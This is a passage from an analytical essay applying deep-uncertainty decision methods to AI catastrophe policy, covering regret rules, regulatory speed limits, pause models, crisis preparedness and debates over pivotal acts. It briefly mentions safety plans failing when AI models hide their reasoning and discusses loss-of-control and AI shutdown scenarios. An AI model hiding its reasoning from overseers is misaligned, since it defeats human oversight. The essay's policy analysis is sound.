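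In the AI example, governments could adopt the package and agree to attempt a halt if certain warning signs appear. Suppose the signs appear in 80 percent of the worlds where alignment is very hard and, as false alarms, in 10 percent of the others. Suppose also that in the very hard case a late halt gives a 12 percent chance of survival, compared with 15 percent for an immediate halt. The plan's chances of survival in the three cases are then 93.1, 64.5 and 10.2 percent. Its average is 55.9 percent and its largest regret is 4.8 percentage points, so it beats all three fixed actions on both measures, though the immediate halt still has the best worst case.

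The plan doesn't need a very good trigger, because it has the smallest regret as long as the signs lead to a halt in more than about 22 percent of very hard worlds. With the trigger in the example, governments could ignore it half the time and the plan would still have the smallest regret. Its advantage is the option value of being able to stop, with the conditions for stopping written down beforehand. But governments would have to build the means of halting in advance, and if they ignored every warning, the plan would be no better than the package.

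### Do these rules rely on hidden probabilities?

Mogensen and Thorstad examine robust satisficing as a general rule for choosing under deep uncertainty. In their version, people choose the action that does well enough across the widest range of possibilities. A possibility can be a future, or a set of probabilities that the evidence doesn't rule out.

They find the rule appealing because an action that looks best under someone's best-guess probabilities can be disastrous under other probabilities that fit the evidence equally well. For example, a person who was 97 percent sure that alignment was easy would do nothing, and would leave humanity with a 1 percent chance if alignment turned out to be very hard.

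Mogensen and Thorstad compare rules by borrowing the image of a committee in which each member holds one set of probabilities that the evidence allows. If the committee judged each action by the worst average result that any member expected, the most pessimistic member would decide everything. If it allowed any action that at least one member thought best, one member with unusual probabilities could get almost any action approved. Both seem poor ways to run a committee. Under robust satisficing, the committee would instead count how many members find each action acceptable.

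The first of their two challenges concerns the counting. Probability can be divided among three cases in infinitely many ways, so nobody can say that an action is acceptable on "most" of them without giving them weights. Those weights look like the probabilities that were supposed to be unavailable. The statistician Leonard Savage made a related objection. Someone who gives equal weight to a 20 percent and a 60 percent chance that alignment is very hard is committed to a 40 percent chance, and could calculate expected values with that single probability.

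Mogensen and Thorstad offer a possible reply to Savage's argument, which assumes that one member of the committee holds the correct probabilities and that nobody knows which. The evidence may be too thin for any exact probability to be correct. The count would then measure how widely the evidence supports an action, not how likely the action is to succeed. They aren't sure this will persuade people, and they point out that supporters of Robust Decision Making often describe probabilities as "unknown", which suggests that true ones exist.

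Analysts usually count futures rather than sets of probabilities, and the reply doesn't help there because exactly one future will happen. Counting each listed future equally is then very close to calling them equally likely. The result also depends on how the futures are listed. If an analyst divides the very hard case into two versions with the same figures, the package's average over the four cases falls to 41.3 percent and the halt's to 43.8. The halt now ranks higher, although only the list has changed. Generating 1,611 futures by computer doesn't remove the problem, because someone still has to choose the ranges and how to sample them.

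This objection is serious for methods that choose an action by counting the futures in which it succeeds. It is much weaker against the search for failures. It is useful to learn that a safety plan fails whenever models can hide their reasoning, whether that happens in 50 simulated futures or 500. Maximin and minimax regret also avoid the problem, since listing a case twice doesn't change the worst result or the largest regret.

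But a rule that doesn't state any probabilities can still imply strong assumptions about them. In the example, all three actions do worst when alignment is very hard, so someone who uses maximin chooses as if that case were certain. *Robust Decision Making with Partially Calibrated Forecasts* (2025), which isn't about RAND's method despite its title, similarly proves that for people who only partly trust a forecast, the action with the best worst case is also the best response to a particular set of probabilities. Anyone considering a worst-case rule can therefore ask which probabilities it implies and whether they believe them.

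### Why settle for good enough?

The second challenge is to explain why people should look for an action that is acceptable in many futures rather than one that is best in many. The economist Herbert Simon, who made the idea of satisficing famous, gave a practical reason: someone looking at apples or houses one at a time can save effort by taking the first that meets their needs. Mogensen and Thorstad point out that this doesn't justify satisficing in the final step of Robust Decision Making, where people compare all the candidate strategies side by side.

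The philosopher Michael Slote defends a bolder view, that it can be reasonable to choose something satisfactory even when something better is just as easy to get. On this view, a seller could reasonably accept a good price for a house while knowing that another buyer would pay more. Few people would want a government to treat the chance of human survival that way. Mogensen and Thorstad note that supporters of robust satisficing can avoid this by using it to reject unacceptable actions and then choosing among the rest on other grounds, such as ruling out any action that does worse than another in every future.

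Their own defence draws on voting theory and treats each set of probabilities as a voter. Under the domain criterion, which the management scientist Martin Starr proposed in the 1960s, each voter supports only the action it rates best. This kind of voting can split support between similar actions. If 60 percent of voters prefer a tax with a subsidy and 40 percent prefer a tax alone, the combined policy wins. But if the ballot lists the combined policy in two versions and its supporters divide equally, the tax alone wins with 40 percent against 30 for each version.

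The same thing can happen in the AI example. If every way of dividing probability among the three cases counts equally, the package is best under 58 percent of the divisions, the halt under 40 percent and doing nothing under about 1 percent. If the package were split into two nearly identical versions, each might be best under 29 percent, and the halt would win. That would be an absurd reason to choose the halt, because nearly any policy can be split into versions.

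Robust satisficing is more like approval voting, in which each voter can support every action that meets a standard. Both versions of the package could then keep nearly all of its votes. This table shows the percentage of votes that each action gets if voters approve any action whose average chance of survival, on their probabilities, meets the standard:

| Standard | Do nothing | Partial package | Attempted halt |
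|---|---|---|---|
| 40% survival | 59 | 76 | 80 |
| 50% survival | 39 | 61 | 61 |
| 60% survival | 24 | 42 | 36 |

The halt wins under the low standard and the package under the high one, so the result depends on which standard people choose. In Lima, people could debate how reliable the water supply should be and reach an answer that regulators accepted, but there is no comparable standard for survival. If the standard were 99 percent, all three actions would fail in all three cases, and the rule would give no reason to prefer the package to doing nothing. A person who dismisses every measure short of a decisive solution is in effect using a standard like this. It may be a good standard for deciding whether to build superintelligence, but it can't help anyone choose among actions that all fail to meet it.

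Lempert and his colleagues often call an action good enough if its regret is small, rather than setting a fixed standard. They argue that decision-makers don't want to look foolish afterwards compared with what they could have done. But regret depends on which other actions are on the list. Suppose someone adds a crash programme to build superintelligence faster, with survival chances of 98, 30 and 0 percent. This raises the best result in the easy case from 95 to 98 percent, so the halt's largest regret grows from 10 to 13 percentage points, while the package's stays at 12. Minimax regret now favours the package over the halt, even though none of the rules would select the crash programme.

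Mogensen and Thorstad therefore prefer fixed standards, especially for catastrophes. They argue that a runaway greenhouse effect that made the planet uninhabitable would be a catastrophe even if people discovered that it had become unavoidable. They admit that their defence is incomplete. Approval voting may be better than voting for a single favourite, but other voting systems need no standard, and one of those might be better still.

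### Futures nobody has thought of

Every calculation from the table assumes that its three columns cover everything that matters. Helgeson finds the same assumption in formal decision theory generally, which requires the decision-maker to have thought of every relevant event. That is very unlikely for a technology as new as advanced AI.

Leaving out one case can reverse the choice. Suppose nobody had considered that a secret project might break the halt, and the chances of survival in that case are 30 percent for doing nothing, 45 percent for the package and 20 percent for the halt. Adding the case raises the halt's largest regret from 10 to 25 percentage points, and the package becomes the choice under minimax regret. Adding a case in which the package's safeguards all share a weakness could instead shift the choice from the package to the halt.

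Robust Decision Making reduces this problem somewhat. Lempert and his colleagues ask participants to suggest new futures and strategies in every round, and simulations can expose combinations of events that nobody had imagined. But simulations can only combine the kinds of events that someone has included in the model, so a model of only droughts and population growth will never produce an earthquake.

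Mogensen and Thorstad mention a more hopeful argument. An action that does acceptably in every future people can imagine may also be more likely to avoid catastrophe in those they can't. Engineers reason similarly when they design a bridge to carry several times the expected load. Mogensen and Thorstad aren't sure whether to endorse the argument, and found no clear evidence that supporters of these methods rely on it.

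The argument is plausible for measures that give people more room to respond to problems in general, such as extra time, better information about what AI systems are doing, or the ability to shut them down, because these would help against many dangers, including some that no one has identified yet. It is much weaker for a plan that analysts have repeatedly adjusted until it passes a particular set of simulations, because the plan may fit those simulated futures too closely.

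Expected value has this problem too. Comparing the package with the halt requires knowing how each would do in futures we haven't thought of, which by definition we can't describe. The philosopher Richard Bradley argues that people who reason with probabilities need only trivial changes to allow for such futures. They can give "something else" a probability of, say, 10 percent, but they still won't know how either option would do in that case.

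### Would expected value do the same job?

The philosopher John Broome, writing about climate policy, admits that the evidence doesn't determine exact probabilities. He still advises readers to "stick with expected value theory, since it is very well founded", and to make the best estimates they can.

Much of the case for robustness is a case against false confidence, which expected value doesn't require. Suppose someone's best guess is that alignment is easy. If they treat that guess as a fact, they will do nothing. But if they give the easy case 60 percent, the middling case 25 and the very hard case 15, the package of partial measures gives a 73 percent chance of survival, against 68 for the halt and 67 for doing nothing. An optimist who accounts for uncertainty would therefore choose the partial measures without needing a special rule. They can also calculate how far their probabilities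 would have to move to change that choice, much as Robalino and Lempert did.

*General-purpose institutional decisionmaking heuristics* accepts that the right action may be the one with the highest expected value, but denies that calculating expected values is always the best way to find it. A detailed model with probabilities for everything can be enormously expensive, and many reputable consultants refuse to build one under deep uncertainty. Extra detail can also make predictions worse when there is little data to support it. Simpler methods may therefore lead to better decisions, even when judged by expected value.

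Whether these methods work is an empirical question, and there is little evidence on it. Mogensen and Thorstad note that analysts have used them too recently for anyone to observe their long-run results. Traditional forecasting has often failed under deep uncertainty, but that doesn't show that Robust Decision Making would have done better. The same dispute arose over *How to think about an uncertain future*, an online essay urging people who plan for the distant future to rely less on expected value calculations. One reader objected that teams of skilled forecasters had clearly beaten American military and intelligence analysts at prediction. Another asked for evidence that the essay's model organisations managed risk well. The essay's author replied that practices adopted by large, established communities deserve some initial trust. Such adoption is a reason to try the methods, but only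 weak evidence that they work.

Forecasts with a good record deserve more weight. The theorem about partly trusted forecasts also shows that if forecasts are accurate on average whenever they lead to a given action, the safest policy is to act on them. Forecasters can build such a record on questions like how fast AI systems will improve, but not on whether alignment is very hard, because the decisive test may happen only once.

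Expected value is least helpful when people with very different probabilities have to act together. Suppose an optimist gives the very hard case 10 percent, a pessimist gives it 90 percent, and each divides the rest equally between the other two cases. By expected value, the optimist prefers the package to the halt, by 72 percent to 67, while the pessimist prefers the halt, by 21 percent to 11. Neither has made a mistake, and averaging their probabilities would probably not satisfy either of them. The plan that starts with the package and has a trigger for a halt scores 72 percent for the optimist, the same as the package, and 17 percent for the pessimist. The optimist loses nothing by agreeing to it, and the pessimist gets more than half of what an immediate halt would have added over the package.

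## What have these methods shown about AI policy?

*Decision-Making under Deep Uncertainty*, a two-part series on the Effective Altruism Forum, was an early proposal to apply deep-uncertainty methods to AI. It encouraged AI governance researchers to build simulation models of people and technology together, vary the uncertain assumptions systematically, and look for policies that still perform well on several goals at once.

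There seems to have been little work of this kind on AI since. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* that testing what governments can do against many possible futures had "yet to be applied seriously to AI". The results described here come mostly from economic theory, one calibrated scenario and experts' judgment, which are reliable in different ways. A theorem is true wherever its assumptions hold, but it seldom gives a number that a government could use. A calibrated scenario gives numbers, but their accuracy depends on the guesses that went into it.

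### A speed limit for a firm that knows more than its regulator

Companies usually know more about their AI systems than governments do, and governments don't know how much more. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, ask what a regulator should do in that position. In their model, a technology is either beneficial or harmful. In each period, a firm decides how far to scale up the technology and can never scale it back down. The firm and the regulator can learn about the danger from wider use of the technology, as in Gans's model, or just from the passage of time, as in Acemoglu and Lensman's. The firm always knows at least as much as the regulator, but it is too willing to expand because it gains more from success than society does or suffers less from the harm.

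The regulator can tax the firm, subsidise it or limit it. Koh and Sanguanmoo look for the policy that gives society the highest average benefit in the worst case, considering every way the firm might learn and every set of preferences of this kind that it might have.

They prove that an adaptive cap on the technology's scale gives the best guarantee. The regulator sets the cap at each date to the scale it would choose if it were in charge and had only its own information, and it updates the cap as it learns more. The firm pays nothing below the cap and can't go above it.

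An invented example shows why this works. Suppose a technology has a 10 percent chance of being harmful. A small rollout would bring society a benefit of 10 if the technology is safe and a loss of 50 if it isn't, for an average of 4. A large rollout would bring a benefit of 20 or a loss of 300, for an average of −12. The regulator would choose the small rollout based on its own information, so it caps the rollout at that size. The firm gets the full benefit but bears only a fifth of the harm, so without a cap it would choose the large rollout unless it learned something worrying.

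Under the cap, the firm holds back from the small rollout only if it estimates from its own tests that the chance of harm is above 50 percent, while society would want it to hold back at anything above about 17 percent. So society is better off whenever the firm stops early. The average result is at least 4 whatever the firm learns, and rises to 9 if the firm finds out the truth before it starts.

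The cap's guarantee protects against a firm that knows little, but the cap lowers the average result when the firm is well informed. If the firm knew for certain whether the technology was safe, it would make the large rollout only when it was safe, and the average result without a cap would be 18. With the cap, it would be 9. Other worst-case rules involve the same kind of trade-off.

The result extends *Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024), in which the firm learns only by developing the technology. The best policy in that model is a fixed fee for taking part, no further tax as development continues, and a hard quota. A tax without a quota can turn out arbitrarily badly. If the harms are rare and extreme, each stretch without a disaster makes the firm a little more confident, enough for it to continue but not enough to satisfy a regulator with the same information, and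 without a quota nothing makes the firm stop.

The 2026 paper adds learning by waiting, which turns the quota into a limit that depends on the date. It also proves that, if the technology has a finite number of levels, the speed limit is the only policy that both has this guarantee and never gives the regulator a reason to abandon it partway. This is useful because governments can't easily bind their successors. The argument also works if a harmful technology becomes safe over time, for example through safety research, but the regulator then has to set the cap differently.

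The theorem supports a form of regulation more than any particular speed. In the model, the regulator is deeply uncertain about the firm but not about the danger, since it still needs a probability that the technology is harmful and a value for each outcome. The model also assumes that there is only one firm, so no rival can catch up, and that the firm can't evade the limit. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where the limits should be, who should decide and how to enforce them. They think the 2023 call for a pause looks premature in hindsight, and that AI may still be some distance from needing any such policy.

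### A ceiling on danger and a deadline on delay

Gan studies a different unknown, how much risk safety research removes. His regulator makes two promises. The first is that the monthly hazard of catastrophe will never exceed a set limit. The second is that no level of AI capability will arrive more than a set number of months later than it would at full speed, because a longer delay would let a rival overtake. Gan asks how productive safety research must be for the regulator to keep both promises.

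The model covers the period between an AI that fully automates software engineering and one that outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. At full speed, this period lasts 18 months. The lab's compute doubles every six months, and the lab uses half of it to build stronger models, 5 percent for safety research and 45 percent to serve customers. Safety research adds to a stock of knowledge, S, which reduces every later hazard by a factor of e^(−S), so adding about 0.69 to S halves the hazard.

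In Gan's scenario, the final system would have a hazard of 2.82 a month if nobody had done any safety research, which means a catastrophe within about eleven days on average. The ceiling is 0.0492 a month. To get under it, the lab needs

S = ln(2.82 / 0.0492) = 4.05,

or almost six halvings. At Gan's central value for productivity, a lab that used all its compute for safety research would need 2.9 months for each halving and 17.2 months in total. The deadline allows 30 months, made up of the original 18 and 12 of delay. So if safety research is less than 57 percent as productive as the central value, no policy can keep both promises.

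This limit rests on a theorem that any policy, however it arranges its pauses, needs at least as much time as the required knowledge divided by the fastest possible rate of learning. Only the 57 percent figure depends on the scenario.

The policy mentioned earlier, which Gan calls "learn-then-replay", comes close to the limit. The lab spends a year only on safety research, then follows its original development path a year late. Its compute quadruples during that year, so it can then develop at the original pace with an eighth of its compute instead of half, and use the other seven-eighths for safety research. This keeps both promises as long as research is at least 69 percent as productive as the central value. Gan's results don't show whether another policy could keep them between 57 and 69 percent.

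The 8 percent risk of catastrophe given earlier assumes research productivity of 69 percent, the lowest the policy can tolerate. At that productivity, Gan's formulas give a risk of about 88 percent at full speed. At the central productivity, the risk is 75 percent at full speed and 2 percent under the policy.

The risk is much lower than the ceiling alone would make it, because the large amount of safety research keeps the hazard well below the ceiling until near the end. A hazard that stayed at the ceiling of 0.0492 a month for 30 months would give a 77 percent chance of catastrophe.

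In exchange for the safety, customers get no service for 30 months and so lose all of the first two years' value. Over five years they lose only 13 percent of the value, because the lab's compute keeps growing and most of the value comes late. A company that depended on its revenue to survive would care more about the early loss.

With better evidence about productivity, customers would lose far fewer services for the sake of safety. If the regulator could rule out productivity below the central value, the policy of this type with the smallest loss would start with a learning period of seven and a half months and then give customers 39 percent of compute. Customers would lose 4.1 percent of services over five years, but still about half of those in the first two years. The risk would again be 8 percent.

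### One group's judgments

Gan takes the main inputs from a worked example by the AI Futures Project: the 18 months, the 75 percent risk, the number of leading companies (three), the one year a rival would need to catch up, and the 40 percent risk under the group's proposed cap.

Gan takes his central value for productivity from the last of these. He treats the fall from 75 to 40 percent as the effect of a 12-month pause at the start, and calculates how productive safety research must be to cause it. By this calculation, a month of research at the usual 5 percent share removes 8.3 percent of all later hazard. Everything else depends on this number, which is derived from one group's guess about a policy nobody has tried. Gan says that these are judgments, not estimates. Other inputs, such as how the lab divides its compute, are his own illustrations.

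The productivity learn-then-replay requires varies a good deal with the assumptions. The second and third rows below come from applying Gan's formulas to new inputs, and the other rows are his own results.

| Assumption | Lowest productivity the policy tolerates, as a share of the central value |
|---|---|
| Gan's scenario | 69% |
| Ceiling of 1 percent a month per company, instead of 1.6 | 76% |
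| Rival catches up in 6 months, instead of 12 | 91% |
| Half of safety knowledge stops working as AI advances | 107% |
| Full-speed development takes 36 months, instead of 18 | 59% |

If half the knowledge is lost, the policy fails even at the central value. Such a loss is a real possibility, since Yudkowsky's case centers on the fear that methods that work on weaker systems will fail on stronger ones. The slower development in the last row makes the promises easier to keep but raises customers' five-year loss from 13 percent to 43 percent.

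Gan also replaces the 75 percent risk with 25, 10 and 5 percent, and the limits stay at 57 and 69 percent. However, he tightens the ceiling in the same proportion as the risk, which makes this result less reassuring. The model also assumes that the lab obeys the rules and that someone can measure the monthly hazard, which nobody can currently do.

### The falling value of a month

Gan's model has its own version of the timing rule, in which the value of a short pause is

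mA − w

for each month it lasts. Here A is the cumulative hazard still to come, m is the rate at which safety knowledge grows, and w is the monthly hazard of standing still. These values come from his formulas, with the lab keeping its usual 5 percent of compute in safety research during the pause:

| Pause begins in month | Later hazard removed (mA) | Hazard while waiting (w) | Net saving |
|---|---|---|---|
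| 0 | 0.119 | 0.002 | 0.117 |
| 12 | 0.106 | 0.018 | 0.088 |
| 15 | 0.090 | 0.051 | 0.039 |
| 17 | 0.057 | 0.183 | −0.126 |

A one-month pause at the start lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 percent to about 72 percent, but the same pause in month 17 raises it to about 78 percent. By then the existing system is very dangerous, and little hazard remains for new knowledge to reduce. The value of a pause turns negative just before month 16, or just before month 17 if the lab moves the compute it had been using for stronger models into safety research.

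This conflicts with Larsen and colleagues' preference for late months, which relied on AI assistants making safety research more productive. Gan tests a version of this with a 12-month pause. Even if productivity triples over the period, it is best to pause at once. If half of early knowledge is also lost, the best time to start is a little after month 9, but this lowers the risk only slightly, to 27 percent instead of 30. Larsen and colleagues had in mind a five- to tenfold increase, which Gan doesn't test. His model also starts when AI can already automate software engineering, so its earliest month is late by the standards of the wider debate.

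A strict ceiling can change the best date to begin a pause. With a looser ceiling of 0.15 a month, rising productivity and the same loss of knowledge, only pauses that begin between months 13.5 and 15.8 keep the lab under the ceiling and protect the final systems. The lab learns too little from an earlier pause to protect those systems, and it has already exceeded the ceiling by the time a later one begins.

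### Six rules in ten versions of the scenario

Gan comes closest to Robust Decision Making in his appendix, where he compares six rules in ten versions of the scenario. The versions differ in how productive safety research is, how well its results carry over to stronger systems, and whether the danger continues after the period ends. Every version has a 75 percent risk at full speed.

The rules are:

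- compute floors, which reserve minimum shares of compute for safety research and customers
- a 12-month pause that moves the freed compute into safety research
- a 12-month pause that gives all compute to customers
- a ceiling, under which the lab slows down just enough to keep the monthly hazard below a limit
- a lag, which makes the lab use older models for its AI research
- a safety floor, which moves compute from customers to safety research without slowing development

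The table shows by how many percentage points each rule reduces the risk. The last column gives each rule's largest regret, calculated from Gan's results.

| Rule | Main scenario | Worst version | Best version | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute floors | 58.6 | 15.3 | 70.9 | 5.5 |
| Pause, compute to safety | 54.8 | 20.8 | 67.8 | 9.9 |
| Pause, compute to customers | 12.3 | 6.4 | 16.7 | 57.1 |
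| Ceiling | 10.5 | −24.5 | 73.7 | 82.5 |
| Lag | 6.8 | −12.1 | 36.0 | 51.8 |
| Safety floor | 29.1 | 7.4 | 43.7 | 31.4 |

The pause with safety research has the best worst case, and the compute floors give the least regret. Both rules move a lot of compute into safety research early, and they have similar results in every version. The ceiling is the best rule in two versions but increases the risk in four. The safety floor does worse than the pause or the compute floors, but it delays nothing, so it might suit a government that could not give up any of its lead.

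The comparison makes all the rules that cause delay look better than they should, because Gan adjusts each rule in each version so that it uses exactly a year. A regulator that didn't know which version it was in couldn't do that. The ten versions are also variations on one scenario, not a wide sample of what might happen, and none has productivity below a quarter of the central value.

### Measures worth taking either way

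In August 2026 the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, responded to the *Pacing the Frontier* statement with 23 recommendations for American policy. IFP accepts that AI companies are rapidly automating their own research, but finds much less evidence about how much this will speed up AI progress or how dangerous it will be. It therefore looks for measures with little downside if the danger turns out to be small, which is a way of reasoning about regret without a formal model.

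IFP proposes that measures taken now should:

- target only AI development that could cause serious and irreversible harm
- slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible
- cost little, or bring clear benefits, even if the danger never appears
- avoid putting more cautious companies and countries at a disadvantage
- avoid setting up regulatory powers that someone is likely to misuse

IFP says its recommendations meet these criteria, but it doesn't score them one by one. Some clearly do, such as its proposal that the government spend $80 million a year on detecting new pathogens in wastewater, travellers and hospital patients. This wouldn't restrict AI developers, and it would be valuable in a natural pandemic even if AI never helped anyone make a biological weapon.

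Research into verification also does well. IFP wants tools that would let one company or country check how another is using its AI chips without seeing its secrets. It says that barely 50 people in the world work on this, even by an optimistic count. The tools would let cautious developers slow down with less fear that their rivals were cheating. If no slowdown were ever necessary, much of the money would be wasted, but companies could still use the tools to verify narrower promises, such as not training their models on dangerous virology data. A good cluster of chips for testing prototypes might cost tens of millions of dollars, so the regret would be small.

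Giving the government's AI testing centre at least $84 million a year is a slightly harder case. Its expertise would be useful against many risks, but IFP also wants the centre to place staff inside AI companies, pay for some of their safety work and advise on export controls. Whether that meets the last criterion depends on how much one trusts future governments with that influence.

Four of the recommendations fit poorly. Two would tighten export controls on AI chips and the equipment for making them. These controls hold China back however careful its developers are, and they affect ordinary uses of AI as well as dangerous research. IFP argues that a longer American lead would give the United States more time to manage the risks. It estimates the lead at about 8 months and thinks policy could extend it to more than two years in the best case. That would be a large gain if American companies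 used the time for safety, but the controls don't require them to.

The other two would make it easier to build power plants, transmission lines and data centres. They meet the third criterion because they would have benefits even if the danger never appeared, but they would also speed up every kind of AI development, including the kind IFP worries about. In Gan's model, growing compute makes a safe policy easier, but only because the policy directs the extra compute to safety research.

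All four may be good policy for other reasons, but someone who doubts that an American lead makes AI safer could strongly regret them, so they are not low-regret in the way pathogen detection is.

IFP also suggests how pacing should work. The government would set risk thresholds in advance and encourage any company that crossed one to move staff and compute from the dangerous research to either safety work or spreading the benefits of existing AI. IFP treats both uses as acceptable, but in Gan's main scenario, a year's pause lowers the risk by about 55 percentage points if the freed compute goes to safety research and by only 12 if it all goes to customers.

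### Preparing for crises nobody can rank

Between 2008 and 2020, an influenza pandemic topped the British government's list of risks. The preparations still failed against Covid because planners had not anticipated a disease that people could spread without symptoms. Mengesha and colleagues use this example to argue that governments should ask which abilities they would need in many different AI disasters, instead of preparing mainly for the most likely ones.

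The researchers collected 28 varied scenarios, including both deliberate and accidental harms, that involved loss of control, concentration of power, biological weapons and cyberattacks. They then listed 65 abilities a government might need, such as restricting a deployed model or acting jointly with other countries. For each pairing of an ability with a scenario, they judged whether the ability would help, whether a government could use it without preparation, whether anything could replace it, how effective it would be and what harm it might do to others. They had time to rate only 13 of the 65 abilities.

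Finally, they ranked the 13 abilities under five decision rules. Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries came near the top under most of them, which suggests that a government could start on these before settling its attitude to risk. The exception was a rule that counted an ability only where it could change the course of the crisis. Mobilising institutions helped a little in almost every scenario but met this test in only 4 percent, while restricting deployed models met it in 32 percent, more than any other ability.

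In some loss-of-control scenarios, 12 of the 13 abilities had no substitute, which is another case of the weakest-link problem. If each of the 12 independently had a 90 percent chance of working, the chance that all of them worked would be only 28 percent.

These results are the team's own judgments, with at most two ratings for each pairing, and Mengesha and colleagues say they consider the rankings tentative. They also recognise that counting scenarios equally means the choice of scenarios can determine the result. Twelve of the 15 emergency scenarios on an American list from the 2000s were about terrorism, which skewed the planning that followed. Their most practical advice is that governments should decide now which agency would lead in each kind of AI crisis. This advice doesn't depend on the counts and would cost very little to follow.

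*The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) argues that AI companies' safety policies concentrate on preventing disasters and neglect what everyone should do when prevention fails. It proposes a new institution, a public registry in which AI companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would file their plans for a shared set of scenarios. They might also post bonds that they would lose if they failed to act. The paper doesn't test which actions work best across the scenarios.

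Uncertainty about thresholds raises a difficulty for plans with triggers. Mengesha cites experiments in which players had to contribute money to avoid a shared climate disaster. When they didn't know where the threshold for disaster was, cooperation collapsed, even among people who understood the stakes and wanted it to succeed. Nobody knows where the dangerous threshold is for AI either, so governments and companies that agree in principle to act at a threshold may each hold back when the time comes. Filing plans in advance would tell each of them what the others intended to do, though it wouldn't reveal the threshold.

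## When the odds are poor, should one reduce variance or seek it?

Many robust actions narrow the spread of outcomes. A cap on monthly danger, for instance, is meant to prevent the worst months. This helps people who expect things to go well, but people who expect to fail may want a wider spread, because a narrow spread around a bad result leaves little chance of a good one.

### Above and below the line

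Suppose a project succeeds if its score is above zero, and the score follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The chance of success is

P = Φ(μ/σ),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z.

| Mean score | Success with a standard deviation of 1 | Success with a standard deviation of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 2.3% | 15.9% |
| +2 | 97.7% | 84.1% |

Doubling the spread of outcomes makes success about seven times as likely for the project expected to fail, and raises the chance of failure by the same factor for the project expected to succeed.

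Biologists use this rule to explain how animals forage. A bird that needs ten seeds to live through the night should avoid a patch that always yields eight and try one that yields either none or twelve. *Desperate Times Call for Desperate Measures* (2021), which applies the rule to assigning tasks, notes that planners who always prefer the safer option lower their chance of success when the expected result falls short. *Modifying Variability and Correlations in Winner-Take-All Contests* finds that contestants should take more risk when fewer than half of them can win, and less when more than half can. When there are few winners, it also helps to do something different from everyone else.

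A gamble can be worth taking even if it makes the average result worse. An ice hockey team that is losing near the end can pull its goalie, replacing him with an extra attacker. Asness and Brown (2018), in *Pulling the Goalie*, estimate from a season of professional games that this raises the team's chance of scoring in any ten seconds from 0.65 to 1.18 percent, and the opponent's from 0.65 to 2.58 percent. With a minute left, those rates give a team one goal behind a 6.4 percent chance of scoring the next goal, up from 3.8 percent. The opponent's chance rises from 3.8 to 14 percent, but that hardly matters, because losing by two goals is no worse than losing by one. Asness and Brown conclude that a team one goal behind should pull its goalie with 5 minutes 40 seconds left, far earlier than most coaches do.

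A pessimist about AI could reason the same way. If humanity's outcome has a mean of −2 and a standard deviation of 1, and survival requires a result above zero, a measure that halves the standard deviation lowers the chance of survival from 2.3 percent to 0.003 percent. It might then seem better to put everything into long shots, such as a crash programme on an untested alignment idea, or a plan for one company to shut down all its rivals.

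### Playing to your outs

Yudkowsky is about as pessimistic as anyone in the debate, but "Death with Dignity" warns against this conclusion. He thinks that in a field as unfamiliar as AI alignment, a plan that seems to have a 40 percent chance of working has practically no chance, and even a plan that seemed certain to him might work only half the time. He adds that reckless schemes usually do harm, because the people who invent them dismiss objections by saying everyone is doomed anyway. The schemes also take resources from work that would leave humanity better prepared to use unexpected good luck. Lying to gain support would do harm too, since people would need to trust one another if such luck came.

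In terms of the bell curve, Yudkowsky is saying that reckless schemes lower the average outcome and are less likely to produce a very good result than their inventors believe.

Ladish took his alternative to "dignity" from the card game Magic: The Gathering. In *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, he explains that a player who is losing badly should stop trying to limit the damage, work out which cards could still win the game (the player's "outs"), and play as if one of them will come. For AI, he thinks this may mean spending most of one's time looking for outs, such as alignment methods that might work, exceptionally talented researchers, or policies that would gain time. He says the idea does not justify carrying out bad plans, and that most violent or crazy plans would fail anyway.

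Several readers thought the analogy would mislead people. Magic players know which cards are left in their deck, but nobody knows all of humanity's outs, and someone who plays for one out may ruin others they don't know about. One reader imagined a hundred people following the advice separately and getting in one another's way. Another pointed out that it is much easier to invent a plan that does enormous damage than one that solves the problem, so a few people who misapply the advice could do more harm than many others do good.

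Ladish replied that people drawn to rash plans tend to be bad at carrying them out, and that too few people were trying to make good plans. He admitted that he didn't know of any outs and was working on things that one might require, which is much closer to preparing for good luck than to betting on it.

### The intention to act alone

The most ambitious long shot is the pivotal act, in which one developer uses its AI to stop everyone else from building a dangerous one. Critch (2022), in *“Pivotal Act” Intentions*, agrees that one company's safe AGI would not by itself stop others from building unsafe ones, but he denies that the company should therefore plan to stop them by force.

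His main objection is that the intention alone does harm, and so lowers the mean outcome, long before anyone carries out the plan. The company would have to hire people willing to treat the rest of the world as an opponent, so other institutions would be reluctant to work with it. As it grew, its staff would start to suspect colleagues who held different views. If it did build a powerful AI, they would feel pressure to use it before anyone could stop them. Rival companies would hear of the plan from people who changed jobs, fear for their property and even their physical safety, and race harder.

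Critch would rather persuade outsiders. He argues that before a company reaches AGI, it will probably develop other surprising abilities, which it can show to influential people who doubted the danger. He thinks humanity should have ways to destroy the hardware of a runaway AI in an emergency, but that AGI developers shouldn't be the ones planning them. *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* describes how many companies and states might each build part of such a system, including devices that disable computers with an electromagnetic pulse. They could do this step by step, without any one of them changing the world all at once.

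Yudkowsky answered that this sounds less frightening only because it is vague. He asked who would run the devices, how they would monitor every computer in the world, and what they would do to countries that refused. He said he had used the example of burning all GPUs to be frank about how frightening any sufficient plan would be. A commenter on Critch's first essay wrote that supporters of pivotal acts have considered governments but doubt that anyone can persuade them in time.

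*Pivotal acts means something specific* objects to general rules against heroic plans because they give no warning when a situation is an exception. This fairly answers the claim that single actions never change history, but it doesn't answer Critch, who describes particular ways this plan would make things worse. Events since 2022 partly support his hope of enlisting outsiders, because some state lawmakers now want to pace AI development. But the United States and China haven't agreed on a joint limit, so the doubt about governments remains reasonable.

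### What a hockey coach knows

A hockey coach can see whether the team is losing, but nobody can see how humanity is doing, and people who have studied the question, such as Bensinger and colleagues and Karnofsky in *Success without dignity*, disagree widely. *Our work is low skill expression* doubts that people working on AI safety can tell how well they are doing. Humanity gets only one attempt, and even in poker, where the scoring is perfect, luck makes it hard to tell good players from mediocre ones for about a hundred thousand hands.

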